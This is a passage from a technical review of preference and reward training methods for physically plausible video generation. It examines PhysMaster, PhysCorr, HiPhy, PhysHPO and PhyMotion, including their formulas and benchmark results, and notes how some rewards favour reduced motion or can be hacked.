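Whether training increases or reduces motion in the generated videos is also unknown, because Cai and colleagues report neither Dynamic Degree nor any other measure of movement. VideoPhy-2 scores cannot substitute for such a measure, since Bansal and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.002) between physical commonsense and the amount of motion measured by optical flow. A still video would usually fail the test of agreement with the prompt, but one that shows the requested action with little movement might pass.

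Evidence from related methods suggests that real winners do not cause motion collapse. Du and colleagues trained the same generator, Wan2.1-T2V-14B, on 12,000 pairs of real and generated videos with matching frame rate, length and shape. Ordinary DPO raised Dynamic Degree from 0.342 to 0.496, and fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.408. Image quality also rose, and they noticed fewer of the artefacts typical of AI video, so the generator had learned both the movement and the look of real footage. In a small test with 18 prompts about human actions, *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that 10 videos counted as dynamic both before and after training with real winners. After training with two methods that relied on learned judges, 7 and 9 videos counted as dynamic.

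One way to reduce the difference in appearance is to let the generator redraw the real video. *RDPO* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to real footage and has the generator remove it, which produces a winner with roughly the original motion but more of the generator's own texture. The loser is an ordinary generated video. In the first round on LTX-Video, an open generator with 2 billion weights, the winner skipped the first eight of the 50 denoising steps. In Wan2.1, an object's path is settled by about the fifth step. The gains were small. The Physics-IQ score rose from 24.40 to 24.63 with fine-tuning alone, 24.71 with preferences alone and 25.21 with both, and reached 25.66 after three rounds.

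Redrawing the winner also removes the guarantee that its physics is correct. People agreed more often that the winner had the more correct physics when it had gone through fewer denoising steps, which kept it closer to the original footage. Yet in the first round of training, these closer winners led to lower overall VBench scores than winners redrawn over 42 steps. VBench mostly measures visual quality, so this does not show that the closer winners taught less physics. It does suggest that a generator learns less well from videos that look very different from its own, and PhyGDPO's unaltered footage differs more than any redrawn winner would.

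## PhysMaster and PhysCorr, which rank generated videos

PhysMaster and PhysCorr take both videos in a pair from the generator, which avoids PhyGDPO's problem with the look of real footage. Because the two videos share the same texture and camera style, a preference between them is more likely to concern what happens in the scene. But the winner, unlike real footage, is not guaranteed to be physically correct.

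### An early comparison of rewards

Three months before PISA, *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (Furuta, Zen and colleagues, December 2024) tested which kind of score is best for ranking a generator's own videos. The team trained a generator with 3 billion weights on 160,000 clips of people handling everyday objects. They then selected 160 prompts from the same dataset for movements that generators often get wrong, such as taking a pen out of a box, twisting a wet shirt or knocking something off a table. The generator made 128 videos for each of 120 of these prompts, and the team scored the videos with five rewards.

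CLIP measures how well each frame matches the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore predict which images people will like. A fourth reward averages the largest 5 per cent of displacements in RAFT's optical flow, so it favours fast movement whether or not the movement is correct. For the fifth, which the study calls AI feedback, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted or rejected each video based on its coherence, physical accuracy and completion of the task.

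The researchers trained one copy of the generator with each reward by DPO and another by reward-weighted regression, which multiplies the ordinary loss on each video by that video's reward. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, this second method is simply fine-tuning on the accepted videos. People then answered the same accept-or-reject question about eight videos per prompt. On the 40 prompts that training had not used, they accepted these shares:

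| Reward | Reward-weighted regression | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| HPSv2 | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| PickScore | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| Optical flow | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| AI feedback | 23.4% | 28.1% |

The generator scored 18.1 per cent before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on its own videos without any reward lowered the score to 13.4 per cent. With reward-weighted regression, three of the five rewards made the generator worse on new prompts, and optical flow made it worse by the most. DPO improved the generator with all five rewards. Furuta and colleagues suspect that DPO did better because it also trains the generator away from rejected videos.

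AI feedback led in both columns, but its three-point lead over HPSv2 under DPO could be due to chance, as it is based on 320 videos. The advantage is clearer over all 160 prompts. People accepted 34.1 per cent of the videos after DPO with AI feedback, 26.2 per cent after DPO with optical flow and 19.4 per cent before training. Gemini was lenient, however, accepting 52.7 per cent of the untrained generator's videos, and its acceptance rate rose by only 3.5 points after DPO.

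The study also contains a clear case of reward hacking. As DPO with HPSv2 continued, the HPSv2 score kept rising while Gemini accepted fewer and fewer of the videos. HPSv2 models what people like in still images, and it is evidently a poor measure of whether a hand really picked up the bottle.

### PhysMaster

Most later systems use DPO to change the generator itself. *PhysMaster* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network, PhysEncoder, which extracts information about the scene from the first image and passes it to the generator. The image shows what the objects are made of, where they are and what they might hit, which all affect what happens next. Nobody has a definition of "physical information" from which to make training labels, so the researchers train the encoder by comparing finished videos. The information it passes on should make the generator more likely to produce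 the physically better video in each pair.

PhysEncoder consists of the image encoder from Depth Anything V2, which stays frozen, and a small trainable head that converts its features into a form the generator can use. Training has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning of the generator and the head together.
2. DPO on the generator, through a small adapter.
3. DPO with the same loss, but changing only the weights of the head.

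For DPO, the generator makes videos from the same image and prompt with different random seeds. Ji and colleagues first tried the method on falling objects, using Kubric simulations like PISA's. Software marks the video closer to the simulated fall as the preferred one, so no person has to rank them. Ji and colleagues justify this by saying that the first frame fully determines the fall, but the PISA example of the two boxes showed that this is true only if the distance to the camera is known.

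Ji and colleagues then applied the method to WISA-80K, a collection of real clips covering 17 kinds of physical event in dynamics, thermodynamics and optics. Human annotators ranked the generated videos for these scenes, and the team reports that 500 labelled examples were enough. The table gives trajectory error and IoU for simulated falls from PisaBench, and VideoPhy's two scores for the wider range of scenes.

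| Training | Trajectory error | IoU | Agreement with prompt | Physical commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1066 | 0.115 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning, no encoder | 0.0522 | 0.136 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, no encoder | 0.0503 | 0.136 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning with encoder | 0.0533 | 0.135 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Then DPO on the generator | 0.0487 | 0.134 | – | – |
| Then DPO on the encoder | 0.0470 | 0.143 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

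The result on falls looks much like PISA's. Fine-tuning accounted for 89 per cent of the reduction in trajectory error, and the two rounds of DPO removed 12 per cent of the error that remained after fine-tuning. On the wider scenes, DPO helped more than fine-tuning, raising the physical commonsense score by 0.07 compared with 0.04.

The encoder's contribution is harder to establish. Fine-tuning the encoder brought no benefit in either experiment. The full method beats the version without an encoder, but it also had a second round of DPO, which the other version did not. On 344 VideoPhy prompts, the difference between 0.35 and 0.40 is about 17 videos if the scores are shares of videos that pass.

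In a more informative ablation on falls, Ji and colleagues applied DPO to the encoder straight after fine-tuning, without first improving the generator. The trajectory error stayed almost unchanged at 0.0531. They conclude that the generator has to produce reasonably correct videos before ranking those videos can teach the encoder anything.

PhysMaster also examines what its encoder learned by reducing the encoder's features to three principal components. After the last training stage, objects in mid-air resembled one another in these components, as did objects on the ground. The paper interprets this as an understanding of the forces involved, but features that record only whether something is underneath an object would produce the same pattern.

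On real falls, PhysMaster had a slightly higher trajectory error than PISA's depth-rewarded generator (0.0299 against 0.0294) but a better IoU (0.468 against 0.433). These figures average over every object in the scene, including those that hardly move, which is why both generators seem much better here than in PISA's own results. In the wider scenes, annotators choosing among three versions of PhysMaster preferred the final one in 67 per cent of cases for rigid objects and 71 per cent for fluids.

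### PhysCorr

Human rankings are expensive. Wang, Wang and Li (2025), in *PhysCorr*, replace them with a reward model, PhysicsRM, which gives each video two scores and combines them:

$$s = \sigma(\lambda)\, s_{\text{subj}} + \big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\, s_{\text{mech}} .$$

Training sets the number $\lambda$ and thus the balance between the two. The first score is meant to capture whether objects keep their shape and material. It comes from DINOv2, an image encoder, which turns each frame $t$ into a list of features $\phi_t$:

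$$s_{\text{subj}} = \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\phi_t\cdot\phi_{t+1}}{\|\phi_t\|\,\|\phi_{t+1}\|} .$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the features of two successive frames, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues then rescale the score by its mean and standard deviation over the dataset. The formula compares whole frames rather than individual objects, so a moving camera lowers the score just as a melting dog does. A completely still video gets the highest possible score.

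The second score is meant to measure how objects move and interact. A language model uses the prompt to write two questions about the mechanics of the scene, the second harder than the first. A vision-language model with 0.5 billion weights, distilled from one with 7 billion, answers the questions based on the video. The score is 0 if the first answer is wrong, 0.5 if only the first is right, and 1 if both are right.

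To train PhysicsRM, people rated the physical plausibility of ten videos for each of 300 prompts, 50 of them chosen because their physics is hard to generate. For DPO, Wang and colleagues used 108 other prompts, a third of them hard; PhyGDPO used 17,000. The generator made four videos for each of the 108 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring videos became the winner and loser of a pair. Because the mechanics score has only three possible values, several of the four videos will often tie on it, and then only the similarity of successive frames decides the pair.

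The DPO loss gives each pair a weight:

$$w = \left(\frac{\beta}{\hat p(s^+)\,\hat p(s^-)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\hat p$ measures how common a score is among all the generated videos, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of winner and loser. ($\beta$ here is the highest value of $\hat p$, not DPO's usual $\beta$.) Wang and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to pairs with a large difference in score. What the formula favours is rare scores. Two terrible videos with nearly equal scores get a large weight if few others are as bad, although the choice between them is almost arbitrary.

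They trained two generators, VideoCrafter2 and Wan2.1 14B, and tested them on VBench and its successor VBench2, which has several scores for physics.

| VBench2 score | VideoCrafter2 before | After | Wan2.1 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 65.63 | 67.13 | 60.87 | 62.59 |
| Motion rationality | 17.24 | 22.41 | 21.43 | 24.46 |
| Heat | 59.18 | 59.90 | 47.37 | 47.62 |
| Material | 42.31 | 43.05 | 62.50 | 61.67 |

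Apart from motion rationality, no physics score changed by as much as two points. The published gains look larger because they are relative, so the rise from 17.24 to 22.41 is given as 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, no human comparison and no control trained on randomly chosen pairs, so it's hard to say how much of the change is real. Training on only 108 pairs is also unlikely to produce a large effect.

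The ablation suggests that the mechanics questions help. Including them raised the mechanics score by 1.44 per cent over a single-score version, or about one point, which would be most of the gain for VideoCrafter2. Some scores for agreement with the prompt fell. The score for placing objects correctly relative to each other fell from 35.86 to 34.57 for VideoCrafter2 and from 81.08 to 80.36 for Wan2.1.

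### The cost to prompt following

A video can obey physics and still not match its prompt. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of videos for a prompt that asks for a lemon slice sinking into water. The winner has the better sinking motion and convincing bubbles, but it shows a whole lemon. DPO on this pair reinforces the whole lemon along with the bubbles.

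Meng and colleagues measured how common this is by generating two videos for each of 10,000 captions with a fine-tuned Wan2.1 1.3B. A judge built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL chose the physically better video in each pair with the help of optical flow and depth measurements, and a separate model, ViCLIP, scored how well each video matched its caption. The physically better video had the lower ViCLIP score in 51.5 per cent of the pairs.

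The 51.5 per cent share of conflicting pairs indicates only a very slight opposition between physics and agreement with the prompt, though Meng and colleagues treat it as a systematic conflict. If the two were unrelated, the share would be 50 per cent, and with 10,000 pairs the difference is probably more than chance. The judge's choices are better described as nearly unrelated to how well the videos match the prompt. Training on them should make prompt following drift a little, but should not steadily destroy it unless the conflicting pairs differ by much larger margins than the others.

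Their remedy is to give less weight to pairs in which the winner matches the prompt less well. If $\Delta S$ is the winner's ViCLIP score minus the loser's, the weight is

$$W(\Delta S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \Delta S \ge 0,\\ e^{\Delta S/\tau} & \Delta S < 0, \end{cases}$$

with $\tau = 0.02$. A deficit of 0.02 reduces the weight to 37 per cent and a deficit of 0.05 to 8 per cent. For the first 1,000 of 3,000 steps, training leaves the conflicting pairs out altogether. The pairs that still count then favour videos that are better on both measures, so the method in effect adds a reward for prompt following to the one for physics.

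| Training | Prompt agreement, VBench | Prompt agreement, VideoPhy-2 (1–5) | Physical commonsense, VideoPhy-2 (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.65 | 3.073 | 3.675 |
| Fine-tuning | 77.51 | 3.063 | 3.743 |
| Then ordinary DPO | 77.01 | 3.073 | 3.755 |
| Then DPO with weights | 77.08 | 3.083 | 3.766 |
| Then DPO with weights, in two stages | 78.25 | 3.130 | 3.775 |

Ordinary DPO lowered prompt agreement by half a point on VBench and not at all on VideoPhy-2, and the generator still followed prompts better than it did before any training. The half-point drop may be noise. As $\tau$ grows, the weights approach those of ordinary DPO, so the weighted version's VBench score for prompt agreement should approach ordinary DPO's 77.01. At $\tau = 0.10$ it was 73.61, well below both ordinary DPO and the version with $\tau = 0.02$. Either the weighting has an effect that its derivation does not predict,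 or the score varies between runs by more than the half-point drop that the weighting is meant to prevent.

The physics gains are small too, and fine-tuning accounts for two thirds of them. Meng and colleagues emphasise a doubling on VideoPhy-2's hard subset, where the share of videos that pass on both physics and prompt adherence rose from 0.039 to 0.078, or from 7 to 14 of 180 videos. Over all prompts, the share rose from 0.234 to 0.258.

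The tests of the judge may matter more than the training result. On 1,000 pairs, the judge agreed with people 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for Qwen3-VL without the extra measurements. When Qwen3-VL rated each video separately, agreement fell to 15.1 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so most pairs presumably received equal ratings, which count as disagreement. PhysicsRM also rates videos one at a time. It was trained on human ratings, which is an advantage, but its mechanics score has only three values, so it could easily produce ties too.

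The best evidence for a trade-off comes from *HiPhy* (Kazimi, Borse and colleagues, 2026), which leaves the video generator unchanged. It uses GRPO to train a language model, Qwen2.5 7B, to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. The local part of the reward breaks each physical process in the prompt into stages, such as an apple falling, splashing and sinking, and a vision-language model checks whether the stages appear in the video and in the right order. The global part scores visual quality, physical commonsense and agreement with the original prompt.

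On VideoPhy-2, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, training on the global part alone gave 72.7 for physics and 75.3 for prompt agreement. Training on the local part alone, which covers only the physical stages, gave 79.2 and 70.4, a gain of 6.5 points on physics and a loss of 4.9 on prompt agreement. Using both parts gave the best results, 88.6 and 79.2. On HiPhy's own benchmark of scenes with up to three simultaneous processes, the local part alone did better than the global part alone on both measures, probably because leaving out a process lowers both scores.

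Rewards that ignore the prompt therefore risk weakening prompt following, but training for physics does not always have this effect. PhysMaster's annotators ranked videos for physics, and agreement with the prompt still rose from 0.59 to 0.67. *PhysPO* addresses the problem by pairing videos that show the same scene and differ only in a local physical violation, so both follow the prompt equally well.

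### Outcomes the generator never produces

Ranking a generator's own videos has a more basic limitation. Furuta and colleagues show that reward-weighted regression and DPO both derive from the same ideal solution. If the old generator produces video $x$ for prompt $c$ with probability $p_{\text{old}}$, and the video's reward is $r$, then the best new generator produces it with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{old}}(x \mid c)\; e^{r(x,c)/\beta},$$

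where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ controls how far training may move from the old generator. The reward multiplies a probability that is already there. Say a ball bounces correctly in one video out of 100, and the exponential factor is 20 times as large for a correct bounce as for a failure. The new share of correct bounces is 20/(20 + 99), or about 17 per cent. If the old share was zero, the new one is zero as well, however large the reward.

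Training samples only a few videos per prompt, so it often misses correct motion that the generator rarely produces. If one video in 100 shows a correct bounce, a pair of videos contains one 2 per cent of the time and a set of four 3.9 per cent of the time. If all of PhysCorr's 108 prompts were that hard, about four would have a correct winner. For the other 104, the winner would be a failure that scored better than the other failures. It might be closer to the right motion, or it might just be smoother. With 20 videos per prompt, as in PhysRVG, the chance of at least one correct bounce rises to 18 per cent.

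The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real generator shares its weights across prompts, so learning to generate a correct tennis ball bounce may make a correct basketball bounce more likely. Another round of sampling can then find and reinforce it. When Furuta and colleagues tried a second round, the share of videos Gemini accepted rose from 56.4 to 58.8 per cent with reward-weighted regression but stayed at about 56.2 per cent with DPO. They suggest that the two videos in a pair had become too similar in quality to rank reliably.

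They also ran into the limit. Gemini accepted only 10.8 per cent of the videos that the open generators CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.1 1.3B made for their prompts, because the objects often stayed still. They saw no sign of improvement with open generators, so they trained their own on footage full of the right movements. Meng and colleagues give a similar example with mixing colours. When the prompt described two coloured liquids being mixed without naming the result, none of the generators they tested showed the colour change, with or without preference training. When the prompt said that the mixture turns orange, their trained generator showed this correctly.

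That second result shows that a prompt rewriter such as HiPhy can make a generator more likely to produce outcomes that it can render but seldom does from a short prompt. There seem to be many such outcomes. Without any change to Wan2.1, the share of its VideoPhy-2 videos that pass on both physics and adherence to the prompt rose from 30.5 per cent to 41.5 per cent with an untrained rewriter and to 68.8 per cent with the trained one. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen generator still limits what the rewriter can achieve.

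Preference pairs made only from a generator's own videos limit training to what the generator can already do. To go further, the correct outcome has to come from outside the generator. Supervised fine-tuning supplies it directly, which may be one reason so many of these systems gain so much from that stage. Another option is to use real footage as the winning video, as PhyGDPO does. *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this some months earlier, in a method called PhysHPO, to avoid the same limit.

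The training set has 21,085 real clips with varied and prominent physics, filtered from 433,523 captioned clips. Each real clip is paired, as the winner, with several kinds of loser. One is the generated video that looks most like the real clip, and another is generated from a prompt with words missing. A third is the real clip with its first and last two frames replaced, so most of it looks exactly like the winner. One further term in the training objective compares the optical flow of the winner and loser, and another compares the real clip's correct caption with an altered one.

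With CogVideoX-5B, the share of videos that passed VideoPhy rose from 39.6 to 45.9 per cent, and the VBench score for prompt agreement rose from 77.3 to 79.3. Ordinary DPO on the same real clips reached only 41.3 per cent on VideoPhy, so putting correct outcomes into the pairs produced only part of the gain. Using losing videos with replaced frames and comparing optical flow together added 3.2 of the remaining 4.6 points. On PhyGenBench, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.61, and ordinary DPO with real winners reached 0.54, which is more than half of the gain.

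## PhyMotion, which tests human movement in a physics simulator

PISA, NewtonRewards and PhysRVG all compute their rewards from the motion of rigid objects. A person has dozens of joints and can throw a ball correctly in many ways, so comparison with a single tracked path or reference video would not be a fair test. *PhyMotion* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) instead recovers a three-dimensional body from the generated video and checks whether a real body could move that way. Training with this check as the reward improved people's ratings of the videos but greatly reduced the amount of movement in them.

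### From a video to three scores

GVHMR, a network that estimates human movement from ordinary video, fits a standard body model called SMPL-X to the frames. The model has 55 joints and a surface of 20,908 triangles. The software transfers the movement to a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and computes three scores between 0 and 1:

$$F_{\text{kin}} = 1 - \tfrac13\,(v_{\text{vel}} + v_{\text{spen}} + v_{\text{lim}}),$$

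$$F_{\text{con}} = 1 - \tfrac14\,(v_{\text{slip}} + v_{\text{gpen}} + v_{\text{float}} + v_{\text{bal}}),$$

$$F_{\text{dyn}} = \tfrac13\,(s_{\tau} + s_{\text{GRF}} + s_{\text{met}}).$$

The reward is their average, $R = \tfrac13(F_{\text{kin}} + F_{\text{con}} + F_{\text{dyn}})$.

The kinematic score $F_{\text{kin}}$ falls when joints turn faster than a set limit ($v_{\text{vel}}$), when one body part passes through another ($v_{\text{spen}}$) and when joints bend beyond their anatomical range ($v_{\text{lim}}$). The contact score $F_{\text{con}}$ falls when the feet slide, sink into the floor or float, and when the centre of mass is not above the feet. The dynamic score $F_{\text{dyn}}$ falls when the movement would need very large joint torques ($s_\tau$), ground forces ($s_{\text{GRF}}$) or total effort ($s_{\text{met}}$).

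PhyMotion may rely on its simulator less than its main text suggests. The main text describes inverse dynamics, in which MuJoCo calculates the forces needed to produce a given movement. The detailed definitions in the appendix are simpler and don't require a simulator. They estimate the ground force from the acceleration of the centre of mass, assuming a body of 70 kilograms, and each joint's torque from that joint's acceleration, assuming the same inertia for every joint.

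The method also never has a simulated body attempt the movement. *FlowHMR* (October 2026), which recovers human movement from real video, uses a trained controller to make a simulated humanoid copy each movement. The reward depends on how closely the copy matches.

### How the formulas favour gentle movement

Several of the terms lower the score of fast movement whether or not it is correct. The clearest case is the effort term, which adds up torque times speed over all joints $j$ and frames $t$:

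$$\text{MET} = \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \tau_{t,j}\,\|\dot x_{t,j}\|\,\Delta t, \qquad s_{\text{met}} = \max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{MET}}{10{,}000}\Big).$$

Here $\dot x$ is a joint's velocity and $\tau$ its torque, which the appendix makes proportional to acceleration. If a person on a rowing machine rows at half the speed, the joints' speeds halve and their accelerations fall to a quarter, so the effort over a clip of fixed length falls to an eighth. An effort of 1,500 would drop to about 190, which would raise the whole reward by 0.015. The term has no lower threshold, so any further slowing raises the reward slightly.

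The speed and torque terms have thresholds, and they favour slower movement only above those thresholds. The torque threshold is very high. For an ankle, it corresponds to an acceleration of 200 m/s². At the 16 frames per second used here, the ankle would have to be 78 centimetres from where steady motion would have put it in the next frame. A limb that jumps across the picture exceeds this limit, but most ordinary movement stays far below it.

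The balance term penalizes even correct jumps. A foot counts as touching the ground only if it is within 2 centimetres of the floor and moving at less than 5 centimetres per second, and any frame without such a foot gets the maximum balance penalty. Under the main text's definition, the floating penalty exempts a body that follows a plausible path through the air, but the balance penalty does not. A training clip has 45 frames, so half a second in the air during a correct jump lowers the reward by about 0.015. For comparison, training raised one generator's average reward by 0.055.

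Hands don't count as support either, so a correct handstand gets the full balance penalty for as long as it lasts. So does a plank, because the centre of mass is too far from the feet. The *PhyMotion* project page includes both kinds of exercise among its example prompts. Because training compares videos of the same prompt, the penalty does no harm if every attempt shows a handstand. But if some attempts keep the person upright, they have an advantage.

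The same terms also penalise real errors. If a joint's position wobbles at random by about a centimetre from frame to frame, its apparent acceleration is about 6 m/s² in each direction, which adds to the effort. A generator can therefore earn a higher reward by removing jitter or by making the action gentler.

### Training with DiffusionNFT

Huang and colleagues train with DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed for image generators. They follow a version that Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Astrolabe*, adapted to fast video generators. Like GRPO, it compares several videos for the same prompt, in this case 24, but it uses their scores differently:

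1. The generator makes the videos, and the software keeps only the finished results.
2. The software subtracts the group's mean reward from each video's reward and rescales the result to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. An average video gets 0.5.
3. It adds fresh noise to each finished video, as in ordinary training, and calculates the correct velocity $v$.
4. The network in training and an older copy of it each predict that velocity. Their predictions, $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{old}}$, go into two blends:

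$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta .$$

5. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2 .$$

The blend $v^+$ is a small step from the old prediction towards the new one, and $v^-$ is an equal step in the opposite direction. While the two networks are still identical, the gradient of this loss is proportional to $(2r-1)(v_{\text{old}} - v)$. For a video with $r=1$, this matches the direction of supervised fine-tuning, so the generator learns to imitate the video. With $r=0$ the direction reverses and the generator moves away from the video, and with $r=0.5$ the video has no effect. Once the networks differ, the gradient also pulls the new network back towards the old one.

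Unlike GRPO, DiffusionNFT doesn't have to add randomness to the denoising steps or record them. On image tasks, Zheng and colleagues found it 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. They also found that rewards collapsed almost immediately without the second half of the loss, which trains the generator away from poor results. Like GRPO, DiffusionNFT reinforces the best of 24 samples even when all of them fail.

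The PhyMotion experiments used two generators derived from Wan 1.3B that are fast because they need only a few denoising steps. FastWan produces the whole clip at once, and Causal Forcing produces a few frames at a time. Huang and colleagues trained a small adapter on each for 330 steps, using 21,348 prompts from Motion-X, a dataset of human movement. Computing the reward took 2.8 seconds per video but lengthened training by only 7 per cent, because it ran while the generator was making the next batch.

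Unlike PISA and PhysRVG, PhyMotion doesn't use supervised fine-tuning to train generators on recorded or simulated footage. It trains them only on their own videos, so none of the change can come from new footage.

### Agreement with people

To validate the reward, Huang and colleagues collected judgements on 1,200 pairs of videos, each made by two different generators from the same prompt. Six annotators chose the video with the better body structure, balance and naturalness of motion, or declared a tie. Excluding ties, the PhyMotion scores matched the annotators' choices about 80 per cent of the time on average, while most other automatic measures matched them 50 to 66 per cent of the time.

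| Measure | Rank correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
| PhyMotion reward | 0.376 |
| Human anatomy, VBench-2.0 | 0.262 |
| Motion smoothness, VBench | 0.252 |
| Motion quality, VideoAlign | 0.161 |
| Physical commonsense, VideoPhy | 0.138 |
| Dynamic Degree, VBench | −0.135 |

A correlation of 0.376 is moderate but clearly higher than for the alternatives. (VideoAlign is the judge from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*.) The account of the human studies mentions leaving out pairs in which both videos already had very high PhyMotion scores. If this applied to the validation, it removed pairs that would have been hard to separate using the reward, which may have made the agreement look better than it would on a random sample.

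The negative correlation for Dynamic Degree means that people slightly preferred videos with less movement, though this may not be because they like stillness. More movement creates more chances for a limb to bend the wrong way, and camera shake or a flickering background also raises Dynamic Degree. However, the three questions didn't cover whether the person in the video performed the requested action. A clip of someone standing calmly could beat a flawed cartwheel on body structure, balance and naturalness, so better results on these questions don't rule out that the generator is avoiding difficult movement.

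### Errors in the recovered body

The reward also depends on GVHMR, which always fits a normal human body, so it may leave out a generated person's third arm. Huang and colleagues tested the reward on 50 severely distorted and 50 clean videos. When one of each is picked at random, the reward scores the clean one higher 91 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for VBench-2.0's anatomy measure. Evidently, severe distortions often disturb the recovered movement enough to lower the score.

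In a second test, the researchers slightly distorted recorded human movements, rendered them as videos and recovered the bodies with GVHMR. The rewards before rendering and after recovery had a rank correlation of 0.874. This is reassuring for videos with moderate errors in movement, but the rendered bodies had normal anatomy, so they were easier to recover than the bodies in many generated videos.

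The process preserved the contact score least well, with a correlation of 0.790. The score's thresholds of 2 centimetres and 5 centimetres per second are very small for a body estimated from video. *GravHMR* (2026), a method from November for the same task, had an average position error of 15.4 centimetres on one standard test. This was 44 per cent lower than GVHMR's error, which was therefore nearly 28 centimetres.

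PhyMotion measures positions relative to the camera, so these errors in a person's path through the world don't directly apply to it. But if the camera follows a runner, the planted foot moves backwards relative to the camera and no longer counts as touching the ground. The balance penalty then applies to a correct stride, and the generator can avoid the penalty by keeping the camera still.

### Better ratings and less movement

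| Measure | Causal Forcing before | After | FastWan before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyMotion reward | 0.871 | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.913 |
| VideoPhy, physical commonsense | 4.06 | 4.29 | 3.90 | 4.39 |
| VideoAlign, motion quality | 1.241 | 1.313 | 1.307 | 1.318 |
| VideoAlign, visual quality | 0.575 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.687 |
| VBench-2.0, human anatomy | 0.886 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.867 |
| VBench, temporal flickering (higher is steadier) | 0.9819 | 0.9957 | 0.970 | 0.9928 |
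| VBench, Dynamic Degree | 0.631 | 0.411 | 0.928 | 0.420 |

(The published overall reward for Causal Forcing after training is 0.902, but its three component scores average 0.926.)

Scores from outside judges not used in training mostly rose, although FastWan's anatomy score fell slightly. Training on human movement did little harm on general VBench prompts, where Causal Forcing's average went from 0.657 to 0.654.

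People also preferred the trained version of Causal Forcing. In 1,487 comparisons involving seven generators, it had an Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses) of 1621, compared with 1553 for the untrained version. A 68-point lead means winning about 60 per cent of comparisons between the two. The trained version also scored 17 points higher than Wan2.2 14B, which has about ten times as many weights, but that difference is within the margin of error.

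Even the 68-point gain is less certain than the published error suggests. That error is about 10 points for the overall ratings, but 33 to 39 points for each of the three questions. Averaging three independent sets of answers would reduce an error of 35 points only to about 20, and people's answers about the same pair of videos are unlikely to be independent. The gain on each question was 58 to 79 points, not much more than the combined error of the two ratings.

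Dynamic Degree, the share of videos that VBench counts as dynamic, fell from 63 to 41 per cent on Causal Forcing (a relative drop of 34.9 per cent) and from 93 to 42 per cent on FastWan (a relative drop of 54.7 per cent). *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026) explains that VBench averages the largest 5 per cent of the optical flow between each pair of adjacent sampled frames, and counts a video as dynamic if enough pairs exceed a threshold. At PhyMotion's resolution, the threshold is about 11 pixels. A clip just above it needs to slow down only slightly to stop counting as dynamic, so these drops don't measure how much more slowly people in the videos moved.

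The physics reward probably caused most of this loss, because Dynamic Degree fell only to 0.570 when Huang and colleagues trained Causal Forcing under the same settings with VideoAlign's motion-quality score as the reward. That version's VideoPhy score was 4.12, lower than the PhyMotion version's 4.29 but still an improvement on the generator before reward training.

The reduced movement may explain some of the other gains. *VBench* (2023) points out that a completely static video can score well on flickering, smoothness and consistency. The flickering measure is based on the average difference between successive frames. If the score is one minus that difference, the difference fell by 76 per cent on both generators. Either a steadier picture or people moving less could cause that fall, so it isn't independent evidence of better motion.

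### Correction and caution

Huang and colleagues ran two more tests to check whether the generator was avoiding difficult actions. Both used only Causal Forcing, although FastWan had lost more movement.

In the first, Google's Gemini judged whether each video showed the action in its prompt. Three raters then judged the pace of 250 videos from each version.

| Result | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|
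| Action fully performed | 13.9% | 21.5% |
| Action partly performed | 40.4% | 36.3% |
| Action not performed | 45.7% | 42.3% |
| Overly fast or jittery | 10% | 4% |
| Normal pace | 88% | 87% |
| Overly slow | 3% | 8% |

The pace ratings on their own would fit a general slowdown. If every clip became a little slower, some that were too fast would look normal and some that were normal would look too slow, so the share rated normal would hardly change. About 15 fewer videos were too fast and about 12 more were too slow. The slowdown made those 12 worse, and it is what one would expect from a reward that favours low effort.

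A slowdown can't easily explain the rise in completed actions, however, because a clip lasts less than three seconds and a person who moves more slowly gets less done in it. If the reward had mainly taught the generator to show people standing still, they should have completed fewer actions. The increase of 7.6 percentage points is therefore the best evidence that training corrected some movements rather than just calming them. But it relies on a single judge, Gemini, which proved lenient when Furuta and colleagues used it to judge videos of object handling.

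Much of the drop in Dynamic Degree probably came from removing unwanted movement. *SNF-Bench* (2026) tested seven generators on long clips from a fixed camera. Causal Forcing had the highest Dynamic Degree but the least stable background, and areas that should have been motionless moved almost as much as the rest of the picture. PhyMotion's reward could reduce such drift, because a person who drifts with the picture seems to slide across the floor. This would also explain why the share of dynamic videos fell by 22 points while the share of overly slow ones rose by only 5.

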